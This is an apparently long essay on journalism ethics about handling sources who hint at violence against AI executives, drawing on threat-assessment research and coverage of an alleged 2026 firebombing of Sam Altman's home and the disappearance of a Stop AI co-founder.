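Attackers often reveal their intentions beforehand. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) studied 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 79 (46.5%) had told someone they intended to do harm. Only 35 of the 79 had spoken specifically of a shooting, while the other 44 had threatened violence in general terms. A reporter who ignored every remark that didn't mention a weapon or a date would therefore have ignored more than half of the warnings. Young attackers were especially likely to tell someone, and 18 of the 21 aged 20 or under had done so.

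The researchers began with people who had killed and looked back at what they had said, so these figures measure how often attackers talk beforehand. A reporter needs to know how often people who say such things go on to attack. To work that out, researchers would also have to count everyone who said similar things and then did nothing.

Some researchers have more usefully compared extremists who became violent with those who did not. Much of this work uses the TRAP-18, a checklist for professionals who assess possible terrorists. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) describes its eight warning behaviours, which tend to appear close to an attack, and its ten longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance or a failed career.

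According to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, several studies found that four of the eight warning behaviours, not including leakage, separated attackers from people who had worried the authorities but did not attack. The four are researching, planning or preparing an attack (called "pathway"); identifying with earlier attackers or seeing oneself as a warrior; a sudden burst of activity related to the target; and a feeling that violence has become necessary and time is running out.

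The evidence is less consistent than that list suggests. One of the studies behind it compared 30 American anti-government extremists who had committed violent or dangerous acts with 28 who had committed non-violent crimes. *Beyond binary* reports that leakage did correlate with violence in that group, while bursts of activity correlated with less violence. Such small groups can easily produce conflicting results. Preparation, identification with attackers and a sense of last resort appear in both accounts, so a reporter has more reason to worry about those.

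Preparation is also the easiest of these to recognise. A source who has bought a weapon, found out where someone lives or chosen a date has done something that most angry people never do. Naming a target means less in the AGI debate than elsewhere, because anyone who follows AI can name Sam Altman, but a source who knew which gate Altman uses would be far more worrying.

Guldimann and Meloy also describe a study of 111 lone-actor terrorists that compared those who carried out an attack with those the authorities stopped. Investigators found signs of preparation in 93% of the thwarted cases and 72% of the completed ones. The difference might mean that people who notice preparation can help prevent attacks, or that the successful attackers were luckier or hid their plans better. The researchers could not tell which.

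A personal crisis calls for a different response. Among mass shooters, those who had previously received counselling had seven times the odds of leaking their plans, and those who had been suicidal beforehand also leaked more often. Peterson and colleagues conclude that leakage may often be a cry for help. They compared only killers who leaked their plans with killers who did not, so the finding does not show that a suicidal person is likely to kill anyone else. If someone making a threat also mentions suicide, a reporter should respond to the risk of suicide, whether or not they believe the threat.

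A reporter cannot use a checklist to predict what one person will do. Guldimann and Meloy write that terrorist attacks are too rare for anyone to predict accurately, and that untrained people should not use their shortened definitions to assess a threat. They also acknowledge that developers who study their own checklist may be biased in its favour. A specialist might still have asked Moreno-Gama questions that Mills did not think of.

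### An example with 200 people

Suppose 200 people post remarks about killing AI executives, and two of them will later try to kill one. A newsroom that reports all 200 to the police will be right once in every 100 reports. A stricter newsroom reports only people who also mention a weapon, a date or some other preparation. If ten people meet that standard, including one of the two attackers, the newsroom will be right once in ten reports but will miss the other attacker.

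| Policy | People reported | Attackers among them | Harmless people reported | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Report signs of preparation | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Report everyone | 200 | 2 | 198 | 0 |

The stricter test is useful because half of the attackers meet it, but fewer than one in 20 of the harmless people do. An attacker is 11 times as likely to meet it as a harmless person. The odds that a given person would attack were 1 to 99 before the test, and they are 1 to 9 for someone who meets it.

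A one-in-ten chance that somebody will try to commit murder is a very good reason to report them. The case for reporting the other 190 people is much weaker, because it would find one more attacker and send the police after 189 more harmless people. A report also may not prevent an attack. If the police stop half of the attackers they hear about, reporting everyone would prevent one attack and produce 198 mistaken reports. The stricter test would prevent half an attack on average and produce nine mistaken reports, or 18 for each attack prevented.

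The real numbers are unknown and could be better or worse than these. But the example shows why earlier silence looks so foolish after an attack. Everyone can then see what the attacker had posted, and nobody looks for the 198 people who posted the same thing and didn't attack anyone.

A newsroom also has options between reporting a person and ignoring them. It could call the police about the ten and respond more gently to the other 190 whom its reporters come across.

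### Reasons to warn and reasons to stay silent

One argument for warning a possible victim is that someone who knows about a threat can hire a guard, change a routine or move their family for a week. A reporter who keeps quiet takes that choice away. The call takes a few minutes and might prevent a murder. A warning may also help the source. If the prosecutors' account is true, a talk with a police officer or a doctor in February might have spared Moreno-Gama a long prison sentence.

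Calling the police takes a reporter little effort, but it may harm the person reported. Armed officers may turn up at the home of a frightened teenager who was showing off. Peterson and colleagues note that people who leak violent plans often face expulsion from school, dismissal from work or criminal charges, and that charges may worsen a mental health crisis. A reporter can reduce this harm by telling the police exactly what the source said and how uncertain it is, but cannot control what the police do next.

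Many journalists would worry more about trust. If people with violent ideas expect reporters to call the police, they will stop talking to reporters. Reporters would then miss remarks that might have alerted them, and the public would learn about these people only after an attack. This harm is real, but its size depends on how often reporters call. A newsroom that calls the police only when it sees signs of preparation would affect few sources, and it would not deceive them if it explained beforehand when it would call.

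Journalists also have good reason to avoid becoming informants. Officers who get one useful tip may come back for notes, recordings and introductions, and a violent group that thinks reporters work for the police may attack them. A reporter can limit these risks by passing on the threat and refusing further requests. Similarly, if the police ask Channel 4 for footage, programme-makers refer them to the lawyers, and the police must apply to a judge. Programme-makers must still never lie to the police.

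Mistaken warnings are most likely to harm lawful AI campaigners. Someone who believes that AGI will kill everyone may write about it in desperate language with no thought of hurting anyone. If reporters treat that belief as a warning sign, they will send the police to many such people. A reporter can avoid most of these mistakes by considering what a source has done or plans to do, and giving no weight to how bleak the source's forecast is.

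These objections are good reasons not to report people for violent opinions. They are much weaker once a source describes preparing for violence, because the danger is greater and far fewer harmless people would be reported. In that case the reporter should warn the police, and usually the possible victim too, even if it means losing the interview. Moreno-Gama's published answers in January don't meet this test, since they contain no plan. But his private message and his refusal to rule out violence were enough to justify asking a lawyer for advice and talking to him again within days. If the unpublished part of the recording includes a plan, Longview should have called the police.

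### Between silence and a call to the police

A reporter who is unsure whether to warn someone can first talk to an editor or a lawyer. An editor who has not met the source is less likely to like them or to need the interview, and a lawyer can explain what the law requires. Small podcast companies may have neither on call, so they should find a lawyer before they start looking for violent sources. A freelancer can use the ethics hotline of the Society of Professional Journalists, though not in an emergency. A newsroom could also pay a threat-assessment specialist to listen to the recording. If the reporter leaves out the source's name, they can get the specialist's opinion without exposing the source.

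The best time to set the limits of confidentiality is before the interview. A reporter might say, "I'll keep your name out of the story, but if I think you're going to hurt someone, I may tell the police." Some sources will then hold back, which is a loss. But a source who describes a plan after hearing this has chosen to take that risk, and may want somebody to step in. Channel 4 does not let programme-makers assure contributors that the police will leave them alone, and it expects programme-makers to get approval before promising unconditional anonymity.

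Sometimes a reporter can warn the possible victim without identifying the source. The warning is useful when it includes something the victim can act on, such as a date or a place. It is nearly useless when the message is only that somebody online wants to kill technology executives, because the heads of the big AI laboratories presumably know that already.

Follow-up is probably the most neglected of these steps. The eight warning behaviours in the TRAP-18 are changes in how a person acts, and a reporter cannot see change in a single conversation. A second call a week or two later might reveal that the source has calmed down, lost a job, stopped arguing and started giving orders, or begun to talk about a deadline. The call takes little extra effort, since a reporter making a programme usually has more questions anyway.

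A reporter can also help a source directly. A source in the United States who talks about suicide can call or text 988, the national crisis line, and the reporter can stay on the call while they do it. It is also worth asking whether a parent, friend or doctor knows how the source has been feeling. The interview is already part of the source's life, and a reporter who offers a phone number has not taken a side in the debate over AGI, although some journalists will feel that this kind of help crosses a professional line.

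### The danger of believing too much

Mills had already seen from the New York Times podcast *Caliphate* what can happen when journalists trust a source too readily. A person who talks about violence may be boasting, and a producer who has spent months looking for such a person has good reason to want the story to be true.

Channel 4 advises programme-makers to ask why someone is willing to discuss crimes on camera, whether they are boasting and whether they understand what may happen to them afterwards. These are good questions to ask about any source who claims to be dangerous. A young man who hints at violence to a well-known reporter may want the reporter's attention more than he wants anyone to die.

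Doubt about a source is a better reason not to broadcast a claim than not to warn anyone about it. Journalists who broadcast a claim as fact tell the audience it is true, so they need strong evidence. A reporter who warns someone only asks them to take precautions or look into it. A reporter can reasonably tell the police, "He may be making this up, but he says he has a gun and he gave me a date," and leave the same claim out of the programme until somebody has confirmed it.

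Producers may be tempted to reverse these standards. They may believe a frightening source while they edit because he makes a better episode, then decide he was only joking because a call to the police might end the interview or bring in lawyers. A team can catch this by comparing the two judgements. If it plans to advertise an episode with the line that its guest might kill someone, it should be able to explain why it has not told anybody who could stop him.

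### Questions for before, during and after the interview

Before the interview, the reporter needs to know which country's laws apply, who will decide whether to warn someone, and whether that decision-maker can be reached at night or at a weekend. The reporter also needs to be clear about what they have promised the source, and to have explained the limits of that promise in plain words. They should try to learn the source's real name and rough location, even if neither will appear in the story, because the police will find it hard to act quickly on a username.

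During the interview, the reporter should let the source supply the details. If Mills had asked, "Is there anyone in particular you think about?", an answer of "Sam Altman" would have told him a good deal. Because Mills brought up Altman himself, he could not tell whether the young man already had a target in mind. It is also worth asking:

- What do you mean by that?
- Have you done anything about it, or looked into how you would?
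- Has something changed recently that makes it feel more urgent?
- Do you think it would be wrong, apart from whether it would work?
- Are you thinking of hurting yourself?
- Who else have you told?

If the answers suggest that an attack is about to happen, the reporter should stop recording and call the emergency services.

After the interview, the reporter should save the recording and every message, and write down on the same day anything said off the recording. The reporter and the editor can then decide whether to warn someone, before either of them thinks about how to cut the episode. They should write down the decision, their reasons, what new information would change it, and the date the reporter will contact the source again. If the source does not answer on that date, they should discuss the decision again that day.

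## Reporting after a threat or an attack

After a threat or an attack, reporters have to decide whom to name, what to quote from a suspect's writing, how to describe the suspect's mental health, and which groups to mention alongside the crime. They usually decide within hours, before a court hears the evidence. Reporters on the AGI debate have faced these choices twice. Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, disappeared in November 2025 after allegedly threatening OpenAI's staff, and police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama in April 2026.

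### A missing activist

The Atlantic published a long account of Kirchner's disappearance after he had been gone for nearly two weeks. Its reporter could not reach him, so the story came from his friends and colleagues. Matthew Hall, whom Stop AI had elected as its leader in October, said the trouble began on Sunday 16 November with an argument over the wording of messages for a demonstration. Hall said Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and punched him several times in the head when Hall refused. Another organiser, Wynd Kaufmyn, did not see this but went to the hospital with Hall, who showed the reporter his discharge form.

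The form is evidence that Hall went to hospital, but not of who hurt him. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes a statement in which Stop AI said that Kirchner accepted responsibility when colleagues met him afterwards. Hall led Stop AI, so the statement is not independent of his account, and "alleged assault" is still the right phrase.

Hall also told The Atlantic that Kirchner had said, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Members called the San Francisco police on the Monday but said nothing came of the call. The group expelled Kirchner and kept him from accessing its funds. On Friday 21 November, after he had missed a court hearing over an earlier protest, colleagues found his home unlocked and empty. They called the police again and contacted security staff at AI companies, and OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter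 in place.

Within a week, a man whom Stop AI's members knew well had allegedly hit a colleague, given up on nonviolence and vanished. They judged that this was enough to report, although they knew of no weapon, date or plan.

Accounts of the threat differ. According to Goldman, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". OpenAI told its staff that he had expressed interest in physically harming employees. Stop AI said that it knew of no specific threat and did not think he had a weapon. The callers may have known something that the group's leaders did not, or they may have put a vague remark in stronger words. All three versions are second-hand, so a careful article would give each one with its source. Reporting only the "murder" version makes the threat sound much better established than it is.

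City Journal's commentary went further, finding in Kirchner and Stop AI the "near-exact conditions necessary to create a righteous assassin", although nobody had accused him of attacking a company. It described him as a disaffected young man fixated on visions of extreme violence. The Atlantic's sources said he could be hot-headed and dogmatic, often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister, and had publicly committed himself to nonviolence many times. Two of them thought he had probably gone camping. City Journal did credit Stop AI with alerting the police, which is important because it shows that the group was not shielding its co-founder.

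Journalists had good reasons to name Kirchner in November. He was already a public campaigner, his friends were searching for him, and the companies needed to know whom to look for. In mid-April 2026, Goldman reported that he was still missing. By then his name was appearing again in articles about Moreno-Gama, whose only known connection to him was a public forum. Stop AI had warned that Kirchner might be a danger to himself as well as to others. He may be ill or dead, and he cannot answer what people write about him. Later articles that mention the lockdown only as background could omit his name without losing anything.

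### Naming the accused

Moreno-Gama is an adult, the authorities released his name, and he faces serious charges in open court. Withholding his name would have protected him very little, and it might have encouraged people online to speculate about other people. Reporters have more choice about how often they use a name and what they publish alongside it.

The parents of a man killed in the 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado, founded No Notoriety, a campaign that asks news outlets to use a mass killer's name only once in each story, keep it out of headlines, and leave out the killer's own statements. The founders had murderers in mind, and nobody was hurt in San Francisco, but their reasoning applies to anyone who hopes an attack will bring fame. Readers lose little when outlets follow it, since they can understand a headline about "the man accused of attacking Altman's home" without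 a name.

The way a headline describes a suspect can do more harm than naming him. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* presents the suspect's guilt as fact. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) correctly says "accused", but also calls him a "20-year-old AI doomer". His views were relevant to the charges, because court documents quoted him on "our impending extinction". "Doomer" also describes many people who have never hurt anyone, so using it like a job title implicated them too. Saying that he "feared AI would cause extinction" would have described only him.

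Reporters also have to be sure that online writing belongs to the person they name. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) mentions essays by "a Substack account using Moreno-Gama's name" and adds that the FBI had not finished its work on that material. This wording is clumsier than "his blog" but safer, because anyone can open an account in someone else's name after an arrest.

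Reporters should take the same care with victims. Authorities allege that Moreno-Gama carried a list of executives' names and addresses, yet some coverage of the attack named Altman's street in a photo caption. Readers did not need to know the street to understand the crime. Altman published a family photograph that day, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker. He normally keeps his family private, so an outlet that reprints the picture should explain why he released it and should not treat it as permission to publish others.

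### Quoting from a manifesto

The federal complaint called the text police found an "anti-AI document". San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said one could describe it as a manifesto, and reporters adopted the word. "Manifesto" suggests a serious political programme with followers. Until someone outside the investigation has read the text, "a document" or "his notes" would be more neutral.

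Some of the text was plainly newsworthy. According to the complaint, Moreno-Gama wrote that he was planning to kill Altman, and that statement is among the best evidence for a charge of attempted murder. Readers also needed to know that he feared extinction to understand why campaigners were facing questions. A reporter can give both facts in a sentence or two without the names on the list, which add nothing to either.

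The line that The Last Invention quoted at greatest length is harder to judge. In it, the writer said he had to set an example if he was going to encourage others to kill. The line is strong evidence of his purpose, but it is also the message he allegedly wanted people to hear. The episode could have paraphrased it and told listeners that he hoped others would copy him. The producers also read out a personal note in which he told Altman to treat survival as a divine sign. The note may bear on the writer's state of mind, but without a clinician to interpret it, listeners learned little beyond how he wished to sound.

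People can still be reading an attacker's manifesto long after the crime. Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* describes Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, as an inspiration to many anti-technology extremists. He used his manifesto to justify nearly 20 years of bombings, arguing that modern technology had to be destroyed before it ruined humanity.

Outlets have the most reason to print a text at length when the police do not know who wrote it, because a relative or former teacher might recognise the phrasing. That reason did not apply in April 2026, because police found the document on the suspect when they arrested him. If the full text becomes public during a trial, reporters could summarise its argument, quote the few lines the lawyers dispute, and leave out the list.

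### Describing mental illness

Just after the attack on Altman's home, Casey Newton wrote in Platformer that the perpetrators of recent violence over AI seemed "too disturbed" to understand that it would not stop the technology. He was also referring to a shooting at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor. Moreno-Gama's lawyer had not yet raised his client's health in court, and the Indianapolis police had not shared details of any suspect. Newton could have condemned the violence just as strongly by calling it futile, without commenting on the perpetrators' mental state.

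Longview Investigations reports that defence lawyer Diamond Ward told the court the defendant was in a mental health crisis and is autistic. His parents said he was "a loving person who has been suffering recently from a mental illness". Each statement belongs in a report with the speaker's name, because the lawyer and the parents wanted to help him and were not giving a medical opinion.

Reporters should not present autism alongside psychosis as if both explained an attack. Autism is a developmental condition, not a mental illness, and a lawyer's mention of it does not connect it to the crime. A reporter should ask Ward why it is relevant before including it, and can leave it out if she has no answer.

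A person in psychosis may act on an idea that many healthy people hold, and the illness may affect how certain or urgent the idea feels. Reporters who treat the accused only as a sick man leave out what he wrote, which makes it easier to blame the health system. If they treat him only as a believer, they leave out his parents and his doctors, and it becomes easier to blame the AI safety movement.

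### The argument over blame

On Sunday 12 April, two days after the attack, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote on X that "doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also blamed doomers' rhetoric, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Angelo (2026) reports in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* that Lehane also wanted industry leaders to tone down their language.

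Nirit Weiss-Blatt made the most detailed case. She writes a newsletter and had told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people. She pointed to the 2024 documentary *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Holly Elmore of PauseAI US holds a sign saying that humanity cannot survive AI smarter than humans. Weiss-Blatt acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence but said she was "raising the stakes about doom". She also called the November lockdown at OpenAI a warning sign, and asked how long people who spread panic expected to avoid responsibility.

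The film's title resembles Moreno-Gama's message about being "close to midnight", but this is probably a coincidence unless investigators find that he watched the film. People have used midnight as an image of catastrophe since the early years of nuclear weapons.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. He said the Luddites, English textile workers of the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery. PauseAI similarly argued that without organised, peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone with nobody to restrain them. This is plausible, but PauseAI has an obvious interest in saying so, and this suspect had access to a moderated forum where he received a warning. If the prosecutors are right, the forum did not stop him, though nobody knows how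 many others it has calmed.

The main organisations and authors in the AI safety movement condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), published the same day. Eliezer Yudkowsky also condemned it and wrote a long post, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, whose title states its conclusion. The post opens with the old libertarian point that every tax ultimately rests on the threat of force, then distinguishes two kinds of violence. The post and the discussion under it also argue on practical grounds that nonviolent movements succeed more often and that factions which abandon their morals lose public support. These practical arguments may persuade someone whom moral arguments do not, but they stop persuading anyone who comes to expect violence to work.

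Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that calling AI an existential threat inspires violence, according to Aventine. The same newsletter quotes the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel, who believes that the movement has a "structural incentive to commit political violence". If that incentive were strong, the movement's leading groups should at least hesitate to condemn attacks, but PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned them at once, and Stop AI had reported its own co-founder.

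Agustín Covarrubias took a position between these. He co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI, and he thought it inappropriate to blame the safety community. But he accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and he wanted the community to work continually on preventing radicalisation. His position is the most useful to a reporter because it leads to questions that groups can answer, such as who moderates a forum, what happens after a warning, and whether anyone contacts a member who seems desperate.

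### Altman and the press

On the day of the attack, Altman published a blog post that mentioned "an incendiary article about me a few days ago", a New Yorker profile in which Ronan Farrow asked whether the public could trust him. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes the post at length. Altman wrote that someone had told him the article made things more dangerous for him at a time of great anxiety about AI, and that he had brushed the warning aside. Now, awake in the middle of the night and angry, he thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

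Altman mentioned the profile and the attack together, though he never wrote that the attacker had read the profile. NonZero Newsletter understood him to be suggesting that the profile had led to the attack. The Decoder reports that he later called "incendiary" a "bad word choice". Outlets that quoted the original remark should have added the retraction, since he had written the remark within hours of somebody trying to burn his house.

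Newton answered that the industry itself had made the debate more heated. In 2015 Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Newton found it hard to see what calming the rhetoric would mean when the executives were more convinced than ever that powerful AI was coming. He added that pointing this out did not imply that Altman deserved to be attacked.

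The reply exposes a weakness in industry figures' case for blaming doomers. If forecasts of extinction radicalise people, forecasts from a company's chief executive should too, perhaps even more, because listeners assume he knows his own product. Moreno-Gama relied on this point when he told Mills that the people building AI, unlike earlier inventors, had warned of disaster.

A warning can be accurate and still frighten someone into doing something terrible, just as an accurate profile of a powerful man can make him enemies, so none of this settles whether the forecasts are true. It is unreasonable to ask people who believe the risk is real to keep quiet about it, but they can be asked to describe it precisely, say how unsure they are, and tell people what they can lawfully do.

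### Evidence that words caused an act

"Helped incite" is a claim about cause, and a reporter can break it into three parts. The accused must have read or heard the words, the words must have changed what he believed or intended, and he must have been less likely to act without them. Evidence that he read or heard the words is only weak evidence that he would have been less likely to act without them.

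There is good evidence that doomers influenced what Moreno-Gama believed. In January, before he had any legal reason to blame others, he named Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy as the people who had persuaded him. He also compared AI to a bridge that engineers thought had a 25% chance of collapsing, a comparison very close to one Nate Soares uses. But when Mills asked about violence, he cited none of them. They had convinced him that there was an emergency, but nothing in the published recording indicates that he learned from them what an individual should do about it.

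There is even less reason to blame the New Yorker profile for the attack. It appeared only days before, but the prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, told the court that Moreno-Gama had planned the attack for weeks. If she is right, the profile cannot have given him the idea, though it could have affected his timing. A search of his phone might show whether he read it.

One attack is also too little evidence to measure how much a warning raises the risk. Suppose five million people closely follow warnings about AI, and without the warnings each would have a one in ten million chance of attacking an AI executive in a given year. That would average half an attack a year, or one a year if the warnings doubled the risk. A single attack in a year would be unsurprising in either case, so it cannot show whether the warnings did nothing or doubled the risk. For the same reason, campaigners cannot use the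 rarity of attacks to prove that their words are harmless.

The surge in coverage after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 offers a better test. Researchers could count threats against AI staff in the months before and after it, and compare them with threats against executives in other industries over the same period. They would have to allow for companies reporting more threats only because they had become more alert, and for the attack on Hugging Face, which gave people another reason to be angry.

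Reporters would also need to distinguish between the motives behind threats and attacks. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton, which tracks political violence, had counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres by April. The note at Gibson's home read "No data centers". Residents who oppose these buildings mostly complain about power bills and noise, and someone angry about a substation may never have heard of Yudkowsky. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has found that a growing number of Americans are willing to tolerate violence in support of their beliefs, so some attacks on AI targets may reflect this wider change and have little to do with AI.

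### Whether coverage prompts imitation

Attacks on AI companies are too rare for researchers to study imitation directly. The nearest large body of evidence concerns mass killings. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (2015), Sherry Towers and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the dates of American incidents, in which each incident could temporarily raise the chance of another. They estimated that each mass killing with firearms prompted an average of at least 0.3 more over about 13 days, and that each school shooting prompted an average of 0.22 more.

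Towers and colleagues used the dates of attacks and did not measure news coverage. They suspected that coverage played a role because they found no such pattern among shootings with fewer deaths, which rarely get national attention. Other researchers doubt the clustering itself. Douglas King and Sheldon Jacobson, in *Random Acts of Violence?* (2017), analysed 323 mass killings from 2006 to 2016. They found no clustering among public killings alone, only when they combined all kinds of mass killing, including killings within families. This is a problem for the theory that news coverage spreads the crime, because public killings attract the most coverage.

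Research on suicide reporting gives firmer results. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020), by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, combined earlier studies. In the weeks after news of a celebrity's suicide, deaths by suicide rose by 13%, and where reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. Reports of suicide in general had no clear effect. The studies were observational, so some of the increase may reflect grief over the celebrity's death rather than the way journalists reported it. The findings also may not apply to coverage of an unknown 20-year-old accused of arson, because the suspect isn't a celebrity and attacking someone else is a different act from suicide.

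The evidence therefore supports still reporting threats and attacks, but with some restraint. The result on methods is the most useful for reporters, because they can leave out how an attacker made or used a device and readers lose almost nothing. Evidence that a suspect's name alone prompts imitation is much weaker, so the main reason to use the name sparingly is that the audience loses little without it.

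When Moreno-Gama mentioned Luigi Mangione to Mills, he remarked on how many people excused the shooting, not on any detail of it. This suggests that public approval may have been part of what interested him, which reporters should consider when they quote online praise for an attacker.

### What the Longview episode added

Longview's episode let the public hear Moreno-Gama explain his beliefs in an interview recorded in January, before an arrest and a possible life sentence gave him reasons to reshape them. The court file could not have provided this, and Mills knew of no other recorded interview with him. Listeners could hear that he supported regulation, accepted chatbots and had practical objections to killing Altman, which complicates the picture of a fanatic who hated technology. Because Longview published the interview, other journalists, including those who later asked whether rhetoric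 was to blame, had better evidence to work from.

Some details of that evidence changed as outlets repeated it. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported that he had discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the podcast's hosts. Longview says he wrote the words in a private message to one of its reporters before the interview.

The editing also favors one side of the argument about what caused the attack, perhaps unintentionally. While Moreno-Gama describes how he discovered Yudkowsky, the episode plays clips of Yudkowsky predicting that AI will kill everyone. Nothing in the episode establishes that Moreno-Gama watched those recordings. A listener hears the warnings, then the young man absorbing them, then the attack, and may conclude that each led to the next. Archive audio is a normal way to make radio less monotonous, but the producers could have told listeners in a line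 of narration that they had chosen the clips themselves.

The episode gave the accused man a lot of attention in return. Most of its 20 minutes are about him, in his own voice, and it was titled as an account in his words. Both the episode and Mills's post reported that anonymous users were comparing him to Mangione and calling for someone to finish what he had started. The post quoted one comment wishing for such an attack every night. Mills did not say how many people had written or read such comments, so the audience could not tell whether they came from a movement or a handful of strangers. He had a fair reason to mention the praise, since it bore on the danger to other executives, but he could have described it without repeating it to his audience.

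At least one copy of the episode ended with an advertisement for the clothing company Quince. Longview's co-founder Matt introduced it by saying that advertising helps pay for the reporting, as it does for most journalism. But an interview with a man accused of attempted murder draws an audience because of the attack, and Longview earns money from that audience. Longview could have released this episode without advertisements, as a newsroom might drop its paywall during an emergency.

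On balance, Longview was right to publish the interview, because the public learned more from it than a possible imitator could. A better version would have left out the personal note to Altman and the anonymous praise, and called the interviewee "accused" in the title. Longview could also have published a full transcript of the exchange about violence, with any details about targets or methods removed. Other reporters could then have checked the order of the questions, and readers could have studied his answers without the sirens and news bulletins edited in between them.
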